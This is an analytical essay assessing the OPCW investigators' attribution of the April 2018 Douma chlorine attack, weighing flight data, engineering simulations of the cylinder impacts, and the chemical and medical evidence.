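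According to the flight data, no helicopter flew over Douma or left Dumayr airbase between 17:40 and 19:04. Observers saw one helicopter over the city at 19:10, 19:22 and 19:26, and two at 19:38. At Dumayr, 32 kilometres away, two helicopters took off at 19:00 and others at 19:09, 19:16 and 19:23. Witnesses and other sources put the flight time at 8 to 15 minutes. An Mi-8/17, the type of helicopter involved, needs about 8 minutes at its top speed of 250 km/h.

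Anyone can try pairing these times. Four of the take-offs match a sighting between 10 and 15 minutes later:

| Take-off from Dumayr | Sighting over Douma | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| 19:00 | 19:10 | 10 minutes |
| 19:09 | 19:22 | 13 minutes |
| 19:16 | 19:26 | 10 minutes |
| 19:23 | 19:38 | 15 minutes |

That leaves one helicopter from 19:00 and one sighting at 19:38. The 38-minute gap is too long for a direct flight, so this helicopter must have circled, which the IIT allows for. There is also a contradiction, because two helicopters cannot have taken off from Dumayr at 19:00 if none left before 19:04. This could be a typing error, a rounded time or a disagreement between two observers, and only somebody with the original records could tell.

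The IIT then considered seven airbases within range. Observers recorded activity at only two of them that day, Sin and Dumayr. The take-off from Sin was at 15:35, which was far too early, and only Dumayr was active between 19:00 and 20:00.

The flight data do little to distinguish an air drop from a staged attack, because helicopters took off from Dumayr about 90 times that day and one could easily have been overhead during a staged attack too. The data could still have seriously undermined the IIT's air-drop explanation if the witnesses had put the attack at 18:30, during the 84-minute gap in flights.

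### Syrian or Russian?

The weakest inference in the argument is from the airbase to the Syrian air force. The IIT found that only Syria and Russia had aircraft over Douma that evening. Both flew Mi-8/17 helicopters in Syria, and Russian forces shared the base at Dumayr. The IIT wrote only that it had no conclusive information pointing to any air force other than Syria's as the operator of the helicopters over the city, which is weaker than having evidence that they were Syrian.

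The IIT did have some positive evidence, which together makes a Syrian helicopter much more likely than a Russian one. Its earlier reports had found that Syrian helicopters dropped similar cylinders on Ltamenah in 2017 and on Saraqib, a town in Idlib province, in February 2018. Sources described a squadron that the Syrian air force had lent to the Tiger Forces at Dumayr. Satellite images from 18 February 2018, the day the IIT says the unit arrived, show two Mi-8/17s that had not been there before.

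The link to the Tiger Forces is harder to judge. The IIT usually says their squadron had seven helicopters, but once says "at least seven". It also reports that at least 11 different Mi-8/17s left Dumayr between 25 March and 11 April. As many as four may therefore have belonged to somebody else, and the OPCW does not explain how the IIT ruled them out.

Russia objected that Syrian helicopters never flew below 2,000 metres over towns because of the risk of ground fire, whereas the IIT's calculations put the drop at Location 4 below about 1,000 metres. The IIT had written in its first report that flying at about 4,000 metres would reduce the risk to a helicopter in daylight. It replied that the Douma flights took place after sunset, in crowded airspace, and that pilots and military analysts considered a lower altitude entirely possible. Jaysh al-Islam had once captured an anti-aircraft missile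 system, but the IIT understood that it was no longer in use. This reply establishes that a low flight was feasible, which is enough to refute Russia's claim that it could not have happened.

Official flight records might have settled the matter, but neither Syria nor Russia supplied any. Such records can also be incomplete. In its report on a 2016 attack on the town of Kafr Zeita, the OPCW (2026) notes that flight logs from Syria's new government show no matching take-off. Experts thought the previous government might have left chemical missions out of the logs.

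### What the IIT declined to rely on

The IIT left some striking evidence out of its finding. According to witnesses, public sources and governments, the helicopter that carried out the attack used the radio call sign "Dika-427". The team also had an alleged transcript of a conversation between this helicopter and Dumayr. It did not rely on the transcript because it could not connect the call sign to a particular flight, and the time of the conversation did not match the time of the attack. It also could not verify the relevance of other call signs, or confirm some witnesses' suspicion that the target was the hospital near Location 2.

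The IIT likewise set aside the account, described earlier, from at least two sources that officers had discussed chlorine munitions that evening. It reached no conclusion about who gave the order. In its first report, it had written that attacks as strategic as those on Ltamenah happen only on orders from the highest levels of the armed forces. In the Douma report, it wrote that the General Command had by then delegated the use of chlorine to operational commanders. Both can be true, since a standing permission also comes from the top, but it remains unclear whether anyone above al-Hassan knew about this attack in advance.

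These omissions help to explain what the IIT means by "credible information", which can still fall short of reasonable grounds. The IIT considered its sources credible on both the chlorine request and the Tiger Forces' squadron, but it had satellite images that fitted their account only for the squadron. It accepted their account of the squadron and left out the request.

This restraint is encouraging, particularly because governments were among those offering the call sign. A team that only wanted to convict Syria would have been tempted to use it. The material may still have influenced the investigators, because they had read it and they describe their method as "holistic", meaning that they judged all the information together. They gave no weights to individual items, so nobody can remove one and recalculate the result.

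### Who can check each step

The table sorts the main items by who could verify them. "No outsider" leaves aside the IIIM, which can receive the IIT's files.

| Item | Main evidence | Who can check it |
|---|---|---|
| Helicopters arrived at Dumayr in February and March 2018 | Satellite images, some of them in the report | Anyone who can obtain the images |
| The shortest flight to Douma takes about 8 minutes | Distance and top speed | Anyone |
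| Names of other Syrian commanders | Redacted paragraphs | States Parties |
| Only Syria and Russia had aircraft over Douma | Spotters, witnesses, military analysts | States Parties with their own radar or flight records |
| The attack took place between 19:10 and 19:40 | 14 witness statements | No outsider |
| Five helicopters flew from Dumayr to Douma | Flight observation data | No outsider, though Syria and Russia could compare their own logs |
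| The Tiger Forces controlled a helicopter squadron | Unnamed sources, plus the timing of the satellite images | No outsider, except for the images |
| "Dika-427" carried out the attack (not relied on) | Alleged radio transcript | No outsider, except whoever supplied it |

Even without the evidence that outsiders cannot check, a reader who accepts from the published physical evidence that the cylinders fell from a helicopter must conclude that the attacker was on the government's side, because the rebels had no aircraft. That reader would not know the exact time, the airbase or the unit, and would have a weaker case for blaming Syria rather than Russia. The flight data would not change the mind of a reader who thinks somebody placed the cylinders by hand, since helicopters were overhead either way. So the hidden evidence matters mostly for the details of the attack, and less for the central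 dispute about Douma than the argument over secrecy might suggest.

### When two sources are really one

The IIT writes that its conclusions rest on the "combination, consistency, and corroboration" of all its information rather than on any single item. Corroboration is strong evidence only if the sources are independent.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a source is four times as likely to report a helicopter over Douma when there was one as when there wasn't. Someone who starts undecided, at odds of 1 to 1, should move to 4 to 1 after hearing this source. If a second, equally reliable source independently reports the same thing, the odds rise to 16 to 1, or a probability of about 94%. But if the second source merely repeated the first, it would have made the same report whether or not there was a helicopter. The odds then stay at 4 to 1, or 80%, even though both cases look like two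 sources in agreement on paper.

Because the sources are hidden, readers cannot tell whether the accounts are independent, and information could spread in Douma in several ways. The spotters' job was to pass on what they saw, so a resident who remembers helicopters coming from Dumayr may have seen them or may have heard a spotter's warning. If the IIT counted that resident's statement as support for the flight data, it may have counted one observation twice.

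Organisations can create the same problem. The Syrian Network for Human Rights (SNHR, 2026) describes itself as a primary source both for all the IIT's reports and for the UN human rights office on deaths in Syria. If both claims are right, anyone who cites the UN and the OPCW as separate authorities on a Syrian attack may partly be citing SNHR twice. Without a published list of the organisations that helped with the Douma investigation, it is unclear what SNHR contributed.

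The IIT could check for this because it knew who its sources were and could ask how they got their information. It says it corroborated information through separate sources. The time of the "Dika-427" conversation also does not match the time of the attack, which is some indirect evidence that the sources had not coordinated their stories, since somebody would presumably have made the times match.

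The best protection against sources repeating the same information is to combine different kinds of evidence. A shared source is unlikely to explain the agreement where the IIT matched witness accounts with evidence that rumours could not affect, such as satellite images, samples of chlorinated wood or measurements. Readers have no good way to rule out a shared source when the IIT matched one unnamed person's account with another's.

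Adding detail to a finding also makes it less certain. The IIT concluded that the cylinders fell from a helicopter, that the helicopter was Syrian, that it came from Dumayr and that the Tiger Forces controlled it. If each of these four claims had a 90% chance of being true, independently of the others, the chance that all four were true would be only about 66%. The claims support one another, so the real figure should be higher, but the full conclusion is still less certain than its most important part, that the Syrian air force carried out the attack.

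### The five reports

As of January 2026, the IIT had issued five reports. The fourth concerns Islamic State. The others attribute six attacks to Assad's forces, by SNHR's count.

The six attributions are also not fully independent of one another. In the Douma report, the IIT cited its findings on Ltamenah and Saraqib as evidence of a pattern, and in the Kafr Zeita report it cited all three. A record of similar attacks is relevant, but a mistake about Ltamenah would have made the later findings look stronger than they were.

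| Report issued | Attack | Chemical and delivery | Held responsible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 April 2020 | Ltamenah, 24, 25 and 30 March 2017 | Sarin bombs from jets on 24 and 30 March; a chlorine cylinder from a helicopter on 25 March | Syrian air force |
| 12 April 2021 | Saraqib, 4 February 2018 | Chlorine cylinder from a helicopter | Syrian air force, under Tiger Forces control |
| 27 January 2023 | Douma, 7 April 2018 | Two chlorine cylinders from at least one helicopter | Syrian air force, under Tiger Forces control |
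| 22 February 2024 | Marea, 1 September 2015 | Mustard gas in artillery shells | Islamic State |
| 21 January 2026 | Kafr Zeita, 1 October 2016 | At least one chlorine cylinder from a helicopter | Syrian air force, under Tiger Forces control |

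## Were the gas cylinders dropped from the air or placed by hand?

The IIT could blame the Syrian air force only if the two cylinders had fallen from an aircraft. Ian Henderson, one of the two dissenting inspectors, thought it more likely that someone had placed both by hand. Outside engineers working for the FFM, and later for the IIT, concluded that the cylinders had fallen. The physical evidence favours the engineers, mainly because Henderson's main argument about the rooftop depends on a drop height that, according to the IIT, he gave no reason for choosing. But some of the replies to him show only that an air drop could have produced the scene, and outsiders cannot check several of the calculations.

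### The rooftop and the bedroom

The two yellow steel cylinders had the same design. Each was about 1.4 metres long and 35 centimetres across, and could hold 100 to 120 litres. Each came with a steel frame, or cradle, that had a heavy nose plate, three tail fins, wheels and lifting lugs.

At Location 2, the cylinder lay on a third-floor terrace with its nose over a 66 by 50 centimetre hole in the floor. The floor is also the ceiling of a second-floor room, and its steel reinforcing bars (rebar) were bent down into that room. The cylinder's valve had broken off. The mangled cradle lay next to the cylinder, tangled in metal mesh, and the cylinder's paint had a grid of marks that matched the mesh. Above the terrace, a corner of the roof and wall was broken.

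The hole at Location 4 was much larger, 166 by 105 centimetres, in a bedroom ceiling about three metres high. The cylinder lay on a bed on the other side of the room, flattened along one side, with its valve in place and its cradle still attached. A water tank beside the hole was undamaged, and the bedroom floor had no hole in it.

People had disturbed both scenes before the inspectors arrived. The OPCW noted in its Final Report that the cylinder at Location 2 had been moved several times and that the metal frame and fins visible in early videos had disappeared. At Location 4, someone seemed to have cleaned a white powder off the cylinder. The IIT later called the changes at Location 2 immaterial to its analysis. That is fair for the holes, and early photographs show how the cylinder first lay, but the position of loose debris can also help show where an object came from, and some of that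 information had been lost.

### Henderson's assessment

Henderson, whose standing on the FFM is disputed, dated his 15-page "Engineering Assessment" 27 February 2019, two days before the Final Report came out. Cobban, a journalist sympathetic to his case, describes several detailed studies in it, some using simulations of the concrete roofs and their rebar. EA WorldView, which is critical of the assessment, refers to an "engineering sub-team" at two European universities.

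The World Socialist Web Site (2019) summarises the two explanations Henderson weighed for Location 2. Either the cylinder fell from an aircraft, made the hole and broke its valve, or somebody put it next to an existing hole. He tested the first by simulating falls from at least 500 metres, in which the cylinder went right through the terrace floor. The real cylinder had not, so he concluded that somebody had most likely placed it there.

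At Location 4, he could find no circumstances in which the deformed cylinder would fit through the hole with its valve intact, or in which it would then move sideways and bounce onto the bed. Considering both sites together, he wrote that "there is a higher probability that both cylinders were manually placed", a statement the OPCW quotes in the IIT's Douma report.

His method for Location 2 was sound in principle. He worked out what an air drop would do, compared the result with the scene, and rejected an air drop because the two did not match. But this rules out only the drops he simulated, from 500 metres or more and straight onto the terrace floor. A cylinder that fell from lower down, or hit something else first, could still have ended up where it was found.

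The IIT's experts objected that Henderson never justified the 500 metres. A supporter could reply that helicopter crews avoid flying low over people who shoot at them, and that 500 metres is already far below the 4,000 that the IIT's first report treated as safer. But this is an assumption about how pilots behave, and the argument depends heavily on it.

### What a 500-metre fall means

Without air resistance, a dropped object that has fallen h metres is moving at the square root of 2 × g × h, where g is 9.81 metres per second squared. For 500 metres, this is the square root of 9,810, or about 99 metres per second (m/s). Air slows a real cylinder, so 99 m/s is an upper bound.

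The IIT's experts worked in the opposite direction. They estimated the speed from the damage and then looked for heights that would produce it. Their results can be set beside the simple formula:

| Drop height | Impact speed without air resistance | Speed in the IIT's work |
|---|---|---|
| 16 m | 18 m/s | Not given |
| 140 m | 52 m/s | About 50 m/s |
| 175 m | 59 m/s | About 55 m/s |
| 500 m | 99 m/s | Not given |
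| 1,000 m | 140 m/s | About 125 m/s |
| 2,000 m | 198 m/s | Not given |

Air resistance reduces a falling cylinder's impact speed by about a tenth over 1,000 metres and by less over shorter falls, so a cylinder dropped from 500 metres would probably land at a little over 90 m/s.

The IIT estimates a speed of 55 m/s for a direct hit at Location 2. A cylinder arriving at 99 m/s would have more than three times as much energy, because impact energy rises with the square of the speed. It is therefore unsurprising that Henderson's simulated cylinder went through the floor. His simulations and the IIT's start from different heights, so they do not necessarily contradict each other on how the concrete behaves. The IIT's experts say he could have concluded at most that the cylinder, if it came from the air, fell from less than 500 metres.

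### The FFM's three outside experts

The FFM had known since mid-2018 that it needed engineers. The team asked for specialists in metallurgy and structural engineering in an unpublished first draft of the Interim Report, which the open-source investigators Bellingcat (2020) later posted. The published version also called for a comprehensive analysis by experts, as al-bab's *Leaked document revives controversy over Syria chemical attacks* (2019) points out.

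The FFM then commissioned separate studies from three experts in three countries, whose backgrounds included mechanical engineering, ballistics and metallurgy. According to the OPCW, the experts used different methods and got complementary results. They found the damage at Location 2 consistent with the cylinder having made the hole. At Location 4, the simulated hole matched the shape of the real one, and the cylinder could have hit the bedroom floor at a lower speed and continued on to the bed.

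They also explained why the cylinder at Location 2 had not gone through the terrace floor. In their view, it first struck the roof and wall above the terrace, which slowed it and changed its direction, so it had enough energy left to break the floor but not to pass through it. If this is right, Henderson's simulations do not apply to Location 2, because they assumed a direct hit. The cylinder could also have fallen from much higher, since nobody knows how much speed it lost against the wall.

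There is less evidence for this explanation than there should be. Security restrictions kept the inspectors from climbing to the top of the building, so they saw the broken corner only from a distance. The Final Report has pictures of the simulated impact, with a note that the angles are only indicative, but its discussion of the cylinders gives no drop height or impact speed for Location 2. A chart for Location 4 is labelled "H150", which might mean a fall of 150 metres, but the OPCW does not explain the label.

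The FFM also photographed a similar crater on a nearby building. Those who believe an ordinary shell made the hole at Location 2 will find this suggestive, since Douma was under heavy bombardment. The FFM considered an explosion there unlikely because it saw none of the fragmentation an explosion causes. The IIT agreed that there had been no explosion, but it did report marks on the upper walls. It found that their pattern did not fit an explosion at the crater and that the lower walls had no fragment marks. It did not explain what had made the upper marks, and its chapter on the impacts does not discuss the crater on the nearby building.

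### Working back from the holes

Two of the IIT's new experts worked on the impacts. A specialist in terminal ballistics, the study of what projectiles do when they hit something, estimated each cylinder's speed and tilt on impact. A specialist in missile trajectories worked out which drops would produce that speed and tilt.

For Location 2, the OPCW reports that about 30 m/s was enough to perforate the terrace if the cylinder struck it head-on. Reproducing the actual crater took 55 m/s with the nose pointing down at 45 degrees. At Location 4, the long hole and the flattened side of the cylinder showed that it had landed almost flat. Breaking through the roof at that angle required at least 50 to 60 m/s, or 72 m/s if the concrete was stronger than the expert first assumed. The cylinder must have been moving slower than 125 m/s, because at that speed it would also have damaged the bedroom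 floor, which had no hole.

The trajectory expert simulated almost 80,000 falls, varying the height, the helicopter's speed and the cylinder's tilt and rotation. Impact speeds of 50 to 60 m/s corresponded to drops of about 140 to 250 metres, and 125 m/s to about 1,000 metres. The cylinder at Location 4 therefore fell from between 140 metres and just under 1,000 metres. The three earlier experts had independently put the minimum height for Location 4 between 100 and 166 metres. For Location 2, the IIT estimated a drop of 175 metres if the cylinder hit the terrace directly, and more if it hit the wall first.

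The expert also had to explain why one cylinder landed nose-first and the other flat. The heavy nose and the tail fins tend to turn a cylinder of this kind nose-down as it falls, but it swings back and forth first. The swinging dies away during a long fall, so a flat landing suggests that the cylinder was still swinging and had not fallen far. The IIT thought it most likely landed flat because the crew had pushed it tail-first out of the back of a helicopter with the rear doors removed.

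Small differences at the start of the fall have large effects on how a cylinder lands. In one pair of simulations, both cylinders fell from 175 metres with the same forward speed and initial rotation, but one started at an angle of 101 degrees and landed flat, while the other started at 105 degrees and landed nose-down. The same crew could therefore have dropped both cylinders on a single flight, although the IIT could not establish whether one helicopter or two had carried them.

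This solves a puzzle, but it also limits how much the simulations prove. A model that can produce either kind of landing after a change of four degrees would fit many possible scenes, so its fit with these two is only modest support. The 80,000 simulations are also weaker evidence than their number suggests, because they all used one simplified model, in two dimensions and without wind. The expert checked some of the assumptions and found, for example, that a cylinder missing almost half its chlorine would still have been stable. The link between height and speed is much more certain than the details of the swinging, because it depends mostly on gravity.

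For Location 2, the trajectory model works only if the cylinder hit the terrace directly, and the IIT could not tell whether it did. This leaves part of Henderson's puzzle open. If 30 m/s is enough to make a hole, and the hole is wider than the cylinder, it is unclear why a cylinder arriving at 55 m/s stopped on top. The FFM's explanation was that the cylinder hit the wall first. The IIT did not spell out what would have stopped it in a direct hit. The cradle's fins were 75 centimetres across, wider than the hole, so they might have caught on the edge before the cradle came off, but the IIT does not suggest this. Henderson was right that the way the cylinder came to rest needed explaining, but wrong to infer from it that there had been no air drop.

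### The drop trials

Two institutions ran drop trials for the IIT, using replicas of the cylinder, cradle and concrete roof. One set of trials examined the damage to the cylinder and the other examined the damage to the roof. The drop height was only 16 metres, because the trials were mainly meant to test whether somebody could have thrown a cylinder off a neighbouring building.

At Location 4, one adjacent building was tall enough for someone to have dropped the cylinder from it, rising about 14 to 16 metres above the damaged roof. A cylinder that falls 16 metres hits at about 18 m/s. In the trials, as the computer model had predicted, a cylinder that landed flat from this height did not break through the concrete. At Location 2, no adjacent building was taller. Together, the trials and the measurements convincingly rule out this version of staging.

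The low-speed trials are much less direct as evidence for a helicopter. The IIT reports no trial at 50 m/s or more, so its account of impacts at those speeds comes from computer simulations. It says the simulations for Location 2 agreed with published experiments, and the low-speed trials give some further reason to trust the model. Dropping a cylinder from 150 or 200 metres onto a copy of each roof would have been a better test, and might have shown whether the cylinder at Location 2 could stop without hitting a wall.

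### Could the helicopter have flown that low?

Russia objected that Syrian helicopters stayed above 2,000 metres over towns. If every Syrian helicopter did so that evening, the cylinder at Location 4 could not have come from one. Without air resistance, a cylinder dropped from 2,000 metres would land at 198 m/s. A simple estimate of drag, based on the IIT's figure for 1,000 metres, lowers this to roughly 160 m/s, still well above the 125 m/s at which the bedroom floor would have given way.

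The IIT's reply, described earlier, showed only that a lower flight was feasible. But a general rule about altitude is weak evidence when weighed against physical damage, since crews break rules and darkness changes the risks.

The reply is more convincing for flights at 1,000 metres than at 175. A helicopter 175 metres above the rooftops is within range of ordinary machine guns, even at night, and Douma was full of armed men. The IIT defends flights "up to 1,000" metres without explaining why a crew would fly so much lower. But its conclusion didn't require both cylinders to have fallen from 175 metres. At Location 4, stronger concrete would raise the minimum height to more than 260 metres, and at Location 2, a collision with the wall would allow a much higher drop. Readers who find 175 metres implausible have reason to prefer the FFM's explanation of Location 2.

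### The hole and the bed at Location 4

The assumed drop height matters less at Location 4. A cylinder dropped from 500 metres would have hit at less than 99 m/s, which is too slow to break the bedroom floor in the IIT's model. The dispute there is about whether the cylinder could have passed through the hole and reached the bed.

The IIT's experts estimated that the cylinder and cradle were originally 167.5 centimetres long, 1.5 centimetres longer than the hole. But the impact had bent the fins and torn the tail end of the cradle. The experts estimated that the damaged assembly was about 150 centimetres long, including a gap between the cylinder and the nose plate that left space for the valve. The fins spanned 75 centimetres, well below the hole's width of 105 centimetres.

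This answers Henderson's objection about the size of the hole fairly well. Some uncertainty remains because the experts could not measure the original length, as the cylinder had shifted inside its cradle and part of the front end was missing. Forensic Architecture, a research group that builds digital models of scenes of violence, worked with Bellingcat to compare the measurements in Henderson's assessment with those in the Final Report. It has published its models of both sites, which makes this one of the few parts of the engineering dispute that outsiders can examine.

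The bed is harder to explain. The hole was near one corner of the room and the bed was diagonally across from it, and the cylinder's nose pointed roughly the opposite way from its direction on impact. The IIT suggests the following sequence:

1. The cylinder broke through the roof, losing most of its speed, and began to rotate.
2. It hit the floor slowly enough not to break it.
3. It bounced, kept turning end over end and came down on the bed.

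A spin around its long axis could have carried the cylinder diagonally across the room. The wardrobe had damage only at the top, probably from falling concrete, which suggests that the cylinder did not hit it directly. Parts of the cradle could have caused the damage to a shower unit.

The IIT calls this bounce "conceivable", "possible" and "plausible", and one of the FFM's experts had described a similar one in detail. But in the summary of its findings, the IIT drops these qualifications and describes the cylinder as "landing on a bed after bouncing off the floor". A dent in the floor would have been good evidence of a bounce, but debris covered the floor and may have hidden minor damage.

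The IIT adds that the bed was as unlikely a resting place as any other spot in the room. Any exact position does look improbable afterwards, but it is more useful to compare how likely the cylinder was to end up on the bed after an air drop with how likely someone was to put it there. The IIT did not estimate either. It is also unclear why someone faking an attack would leave the cylinder across the room from the hole it was supposed to have come through. The bounce remains an unproven explanation for the cylinder's odd position, which doesn't clearly favour either side.

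### Carrying, firing and launching

Placing the cylinders by hand would have been difficult. The IIT estimated that each cylinder and cradle weighed 297 kilograms when full. People would have had to carry them up several flights of stairs in two buildings, in a crowded city under bombardment. At Location 2, they would also have had to get the cylinder through a narrow door or a small window. In *The OPCW Douma Leaks Part 3* (2020), Bellingcat also examined what manual placement would have required and complained that Henderson had left out this context.

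The weight is a weaker objection to manual placement than it looks, because several strong people could probably have carried each cylinder. Liquid chlorine weighs about 1.4 kilograms per litre, so the contents may have made up around half of the total weight, and a team could have carried the cradle separately. The damage is harder to explain. The team would have needed holes of suitable shapes, with the rebar bent inwards, and cylinders already dented to match. The IIT considered the bars inconsistent with holes made by hand tools such as crowbars, a possibility it linked to a Russian statement of July 2019.

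The grid marks on the Location 2 cylinder are particularly difficult to reconcile with the theory that it was placed by hand, since they suggest that it struck the mesh hard. In an early video, the exposed end of the cylinder looks white, although it was plainly yellow the next day. The IIT thought the white was probably frost, which forms when liquefied gas escapes quickly and chills the metal. Frost would mean that the cylinder was not just an empty prop, but it would not show how the cylinder got there, because somebody could have carried up a full one and broken the valve.

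The cradles also suggest that the cylinders were dropped from the air. Similar frames had turned up after the attacks on Ltamenah and Saraqib, and having only three fins makes it easier for a crew to slide a cylinder across a cabin floor, because a fourth would scrape. However, rebels could in principle have reused or copied a cradle, and the IIT said the cradle was not decisive.

The team also considered weapons fired from the ground. Improvised rockets used in Syria were much smaller than these cylinders, and neither site had remains of a rocket motor. Jaysh al-Islam owned at least one "hell cannon", a type of large homemade mortar that can fire projectiles of up to 800 kilograms. But the projectile has to fit closely inside the barrel for the propellant gas to push it out, and the fixed fins on these cylinders were more than twice as wide as the cylinders. A barrel big enough for both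 cylinder and fins would have been enormous, and the IIT found no evidence that one existed. A jet was also an unlikely source, because cylinders dropped from one would have been moving forward much faster than the damage indicates.

### What the unpublished studies could settle

Robinson, in *The Continuing Deception Over the Douma Alleged Chemical Weapons Attack*, argues that the IIT repeated the anomalies the dissenting inspectors had identified without resolving them. This is partly right about the engineering. The IIT did not establish why the cylinder at Location 2 stopped where it did, and it suggested how the cylinder at Location 4 could have reached the bed but did not demonstrate it. However, it explained the size of the hole well and showed that Henderson's conclusion about Location 2 depended on the 500-metre minimum. The unexplained details would justify rejecting an air drop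 only if staging explained the whole scene better, and staging leaves more of the scene unexplained.

The three expert studies for the FFM would help most with the remaining questions. The IIT had access to them and summarised their findings, but the OPCW confirms that the studies are not public. Without them, outsiders do not know what concrete strength and thickness the experts assumed, how they modelled the rebar or how much speed they thought the cylinder lost against the wall. Changing the assumed strength alone raised the IIT's minimum speed at Location 4 from 50–60 m/s to 72 m/s, and the published report does not give either strength. Outsiders also cannot see the detailed bounce scenario or tell how far the three experts disagreed about Location 2, where the IIT says there was no consensus on the drop height.

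Publishing these inputs would not endanger a witness. It would let another engineer run Henderson's 500-metre simulation with the FFM's concrete, or a 175-metre simulation with Henderson's concrete, and see whether the height explains the whole difference between the two results.

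## Did chlorine kill the victims, and what did the published reports leave out?

Chlorine gas was very probably present in both buildings, and it is the most likely cause of the deaths at Location 2. The medical evidence is weaker than the chemical evidence, partly because no investigator examined the bodies. Brendan Whelan, the second dissenting inspector, disputed both kinds of evidence. He thought the chlorinated compounds in the samples were at levels found in ordinary surroundings, and the OPCW has since done a lot more work on the chemistry. On the medical evidence, German toxicologists had told the OPCW in June 2018 that the deaths did not match chlorine, but its published reports do not mention this advice.

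### Why chlorine is hard to prove

Chlorine reacts with so many things that it disappears from a site within hours. The FFM reached Location 2 fourteen days after the attack and Location 4 eighteen days after, so it could only look for what the gas had left behind.

When chlorine meets moisture, it forms hypochlorous acid and hydrochloric acid, which react with other substances and produce chlorinated versions of them. Investigators relied mainly on two kinds of product:

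- **Bornyl chloride** forms in conifer wood when hydrogen chloride reacts with alpha-pinene, a natural compound in the wood.
- **Chlorinated phenols** form when reactive chlorine attacks phenols, which are present in wood, concrete and many other materials. Trichlorophenol has three chlorine atoms, tetrachlorophenol has four, and pentachlorophenol, a wood preservative, has five.

Bornyl chloride and trichlorophenol can both form without chlorine gas. In the Final Report, the OPCW acknowledged that hydrochloric acid could produce the first and household bleach the second. It then argued that the samples had been in contact with either chlorine gas or hypochlorous acid, and that chlorine gas was probably there first because it turns into hypochlorous acid in water. This argument is weak because diluted bleach also contains hypochlorous acid.

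The FFM had to rely on visual inspection to rule out bleach, and it saw no bleach stains or discoloration in either building. At Location 4, it also found corrosion on the chandelier, bedside lamps, pipes and drawer handles, as a corrosive gas would cause. At Location 2, where people had died, it could not tell whether the corrosion was natural.

The bodies might have provided better evidence. The OPCW told Syria on 26 April 2018 that it intended to exhume some of them, and Syria replied on 4 May with a list of conditions. Syria later complained that the OPCW had never followed up. The OPCW (2019) said in its written answers to Syria and Russia that it had dropped the idea because of the time that had passed.

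### How the wording changed

Whelan was the main author of the first draft of the Interim Report, which WikiLeaks later published. OPCW officials replaced it with a shorter text, then withdrew that text when Whelan protested. The OPCW (2018) then published a more cautious Interim Report on 6 July. Bellingcat posted a June 2018 OPCW document, *Report on the Progress of the Fact-Finding Mission Regarding the Incident* (2018), that appears to be the shorter text because it contains the phrases Whelan objected to.

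| | Whelan's draft | Shorter replacement | Interim Report | Final Report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chlorinated compounds | Came from a chemical containing reactive chlorine | Came from chlorine or another "reactive chlorine-containing chemical" | Present, but their significance is still under study | Came from reactive chlorine, likely chlorine gas |
| Concentrations | Mostly parts per billion, according to Whelan's protest email | "High levels" | No description | "Levels", without figures |
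| Cylinders as the source | Possible, but not enough evidence | Likely | Still under study | Possible |
| Cause of death | Signs did not fit chlorine | No discussion | No discussion | No precise link to a specific chemical |

Whelan's draft offered two possible explanations for the mismatch between the chemistry and the symptoms. Either another toxic chemical had killed the victims and nobody had detected it, or they had died from something unrelated to chemicals. The draft therefore left open the possibility of a chemical attack, and it did not conclude that anyone had staged one.

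The replacement made the strongest claims about the concentrations and the cylinders, but only the Final Report concluded that a toxic chemical had been used as a weapon. Bellingcat compared Whelan's protest email with the Final Report and argued that the OPCW had largely accepted his points. This is right about the concentrations, which the OPCW no longer called high, and about the cylinders, which it now called a "possible" source rather than the "likely" one. It is only partly right about the cause of death. The Final Report has a long section on symptoms, which the replacement lacked, and does not attribute them to chlorine, but it leaves out that experts had advised against chlorine as the cause.

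### Were the compounds just ordinary background?

Whelan wrote in his email that most of the compounds were present only in parts per billion, some at just one or two. One part per billion is a gram in a thousand tonnes. Treated water, cleaning products and pesticides can leave chlorinated compounds in a building, so traces like these might have been there before 7 April.

The OPCW could have answered this directly by publishing the concentrations alongside those from unaffected buildings, but it has not. The results table in the June 2018 text lists compounds without amounts, and neither the Final Report's discussion of the results nor the IIT's chemistry chapter gives any.

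A low concentration doesn't prove that a compound was background, though, because the amount that forms depends on how much phenol or pinene the material contains as well as how much chlorine reached it. Comparing samples from different places is more useful, and the IIT did this in several ways.

A concrete control sample from 20 metres west of the entrance to Location 2 had no reportable chlorinated phenols. Debris from across the street had phenols with one or two chlorine atoms, debris from the edge of the crater had trichlorophenol, and a piece from the room underneath had both trichlorophenol and tetrachlorophenol. Chlorination increased towards the cylinder, as expected if the cylinder was the source. But the comparison relies on only one control sample, and a proper survey of background levels would need many.

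The IIT also used a laboratory experiment that exposed pieces of the FFM's wood samples to concentrated chlorine and measured how much more trichlorophenol formed. Wood that had already reacted heavily with chlorine should have less phenol left to react. Trichlorophenol rose about fivefold in the samples with the most prior exposure, meaning they already held about a fifth of what they could form, and about a hundredfold in those with the least. The heavily exposed pieces came from floor level and the others from about two metres up, which fits a gas heavier than air.

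This is a clever answer to Whelan because it compares each sample with its own capacity and does not depend on the absolute concentration. But the OPCW does not report how wood from an unaffected building in Douma would have performed. The records also conflict on who collected one of the heavily exposed pieces, the timber from the room under the cylinder. The IIT says the FFM collected it, but a footnote in the June 2018 text lists a sample with the same number and description among those that witnesses handed over. The inspectors themselves collected the other heavily exposed piece, which came from a partition frame in the basement.

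Finally, the IIT sent a forensic institute a copper wire that the FFM had collected from the ceiling of that room but never had analysed. The wire's green surface layer matched copper exposed to chlorine gas and did not match natural corrosion or exposure to salt. This largely settled what the FFM had been unable to establish about corrosion at Location 2, using a method that did not involve phenols.

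Russia also objected that two laboratories had analysed the same 33 environmental samples but, by its count, reported the same chlorinated compound in only one case. The OPCW replied only that it considered each laboratory's findings factual, which doesn't explain the difference. The June 2018 results table suggests that the laboratories were looking for different compounds. One repeatedly reported chlorinated acetic acids, which the second did not list, and the second found trichlorophenol in wood where the first had reported none. If so, the results complement each other but don't independently confirm most individual findings.

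In the same 2019 submission, Russia wrote that it did not challenge the findings on the "possible presence of molecular chlorine on the cylinders". It argued that somebody had put the cylinders there by hand.

### Bleach, pesticides and a sample from a third party

The IIT asked a chemist who had not worked on Douma before whether somebody could have faked the results with bleach. The chemist's main argument against this was that the samples contained tetrachlorophenol, a phenol with four chlorine atoms. Each chlorine atom on a phenol makes the next one harder to add. Bleach can add three, but the IIT found no published case of it adding a fourth, and concluded that this required chlorine gas at a very high concentration. The IIT does not report any test in which a laboratory soaked similar concrete and fabric in bleach. The argument would be stronger if such a test had produced no tetrachlorophenol.

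Tetrachlorophenol also occurs in pesticides based on pentachlorophenol, at 5 to 10% of the product. The IIT ruled out these pesticides as the source because the samples had no pentachlorophenol, and it knew of no process in a residential building that would remove the main ingredient and leave the contaminant.

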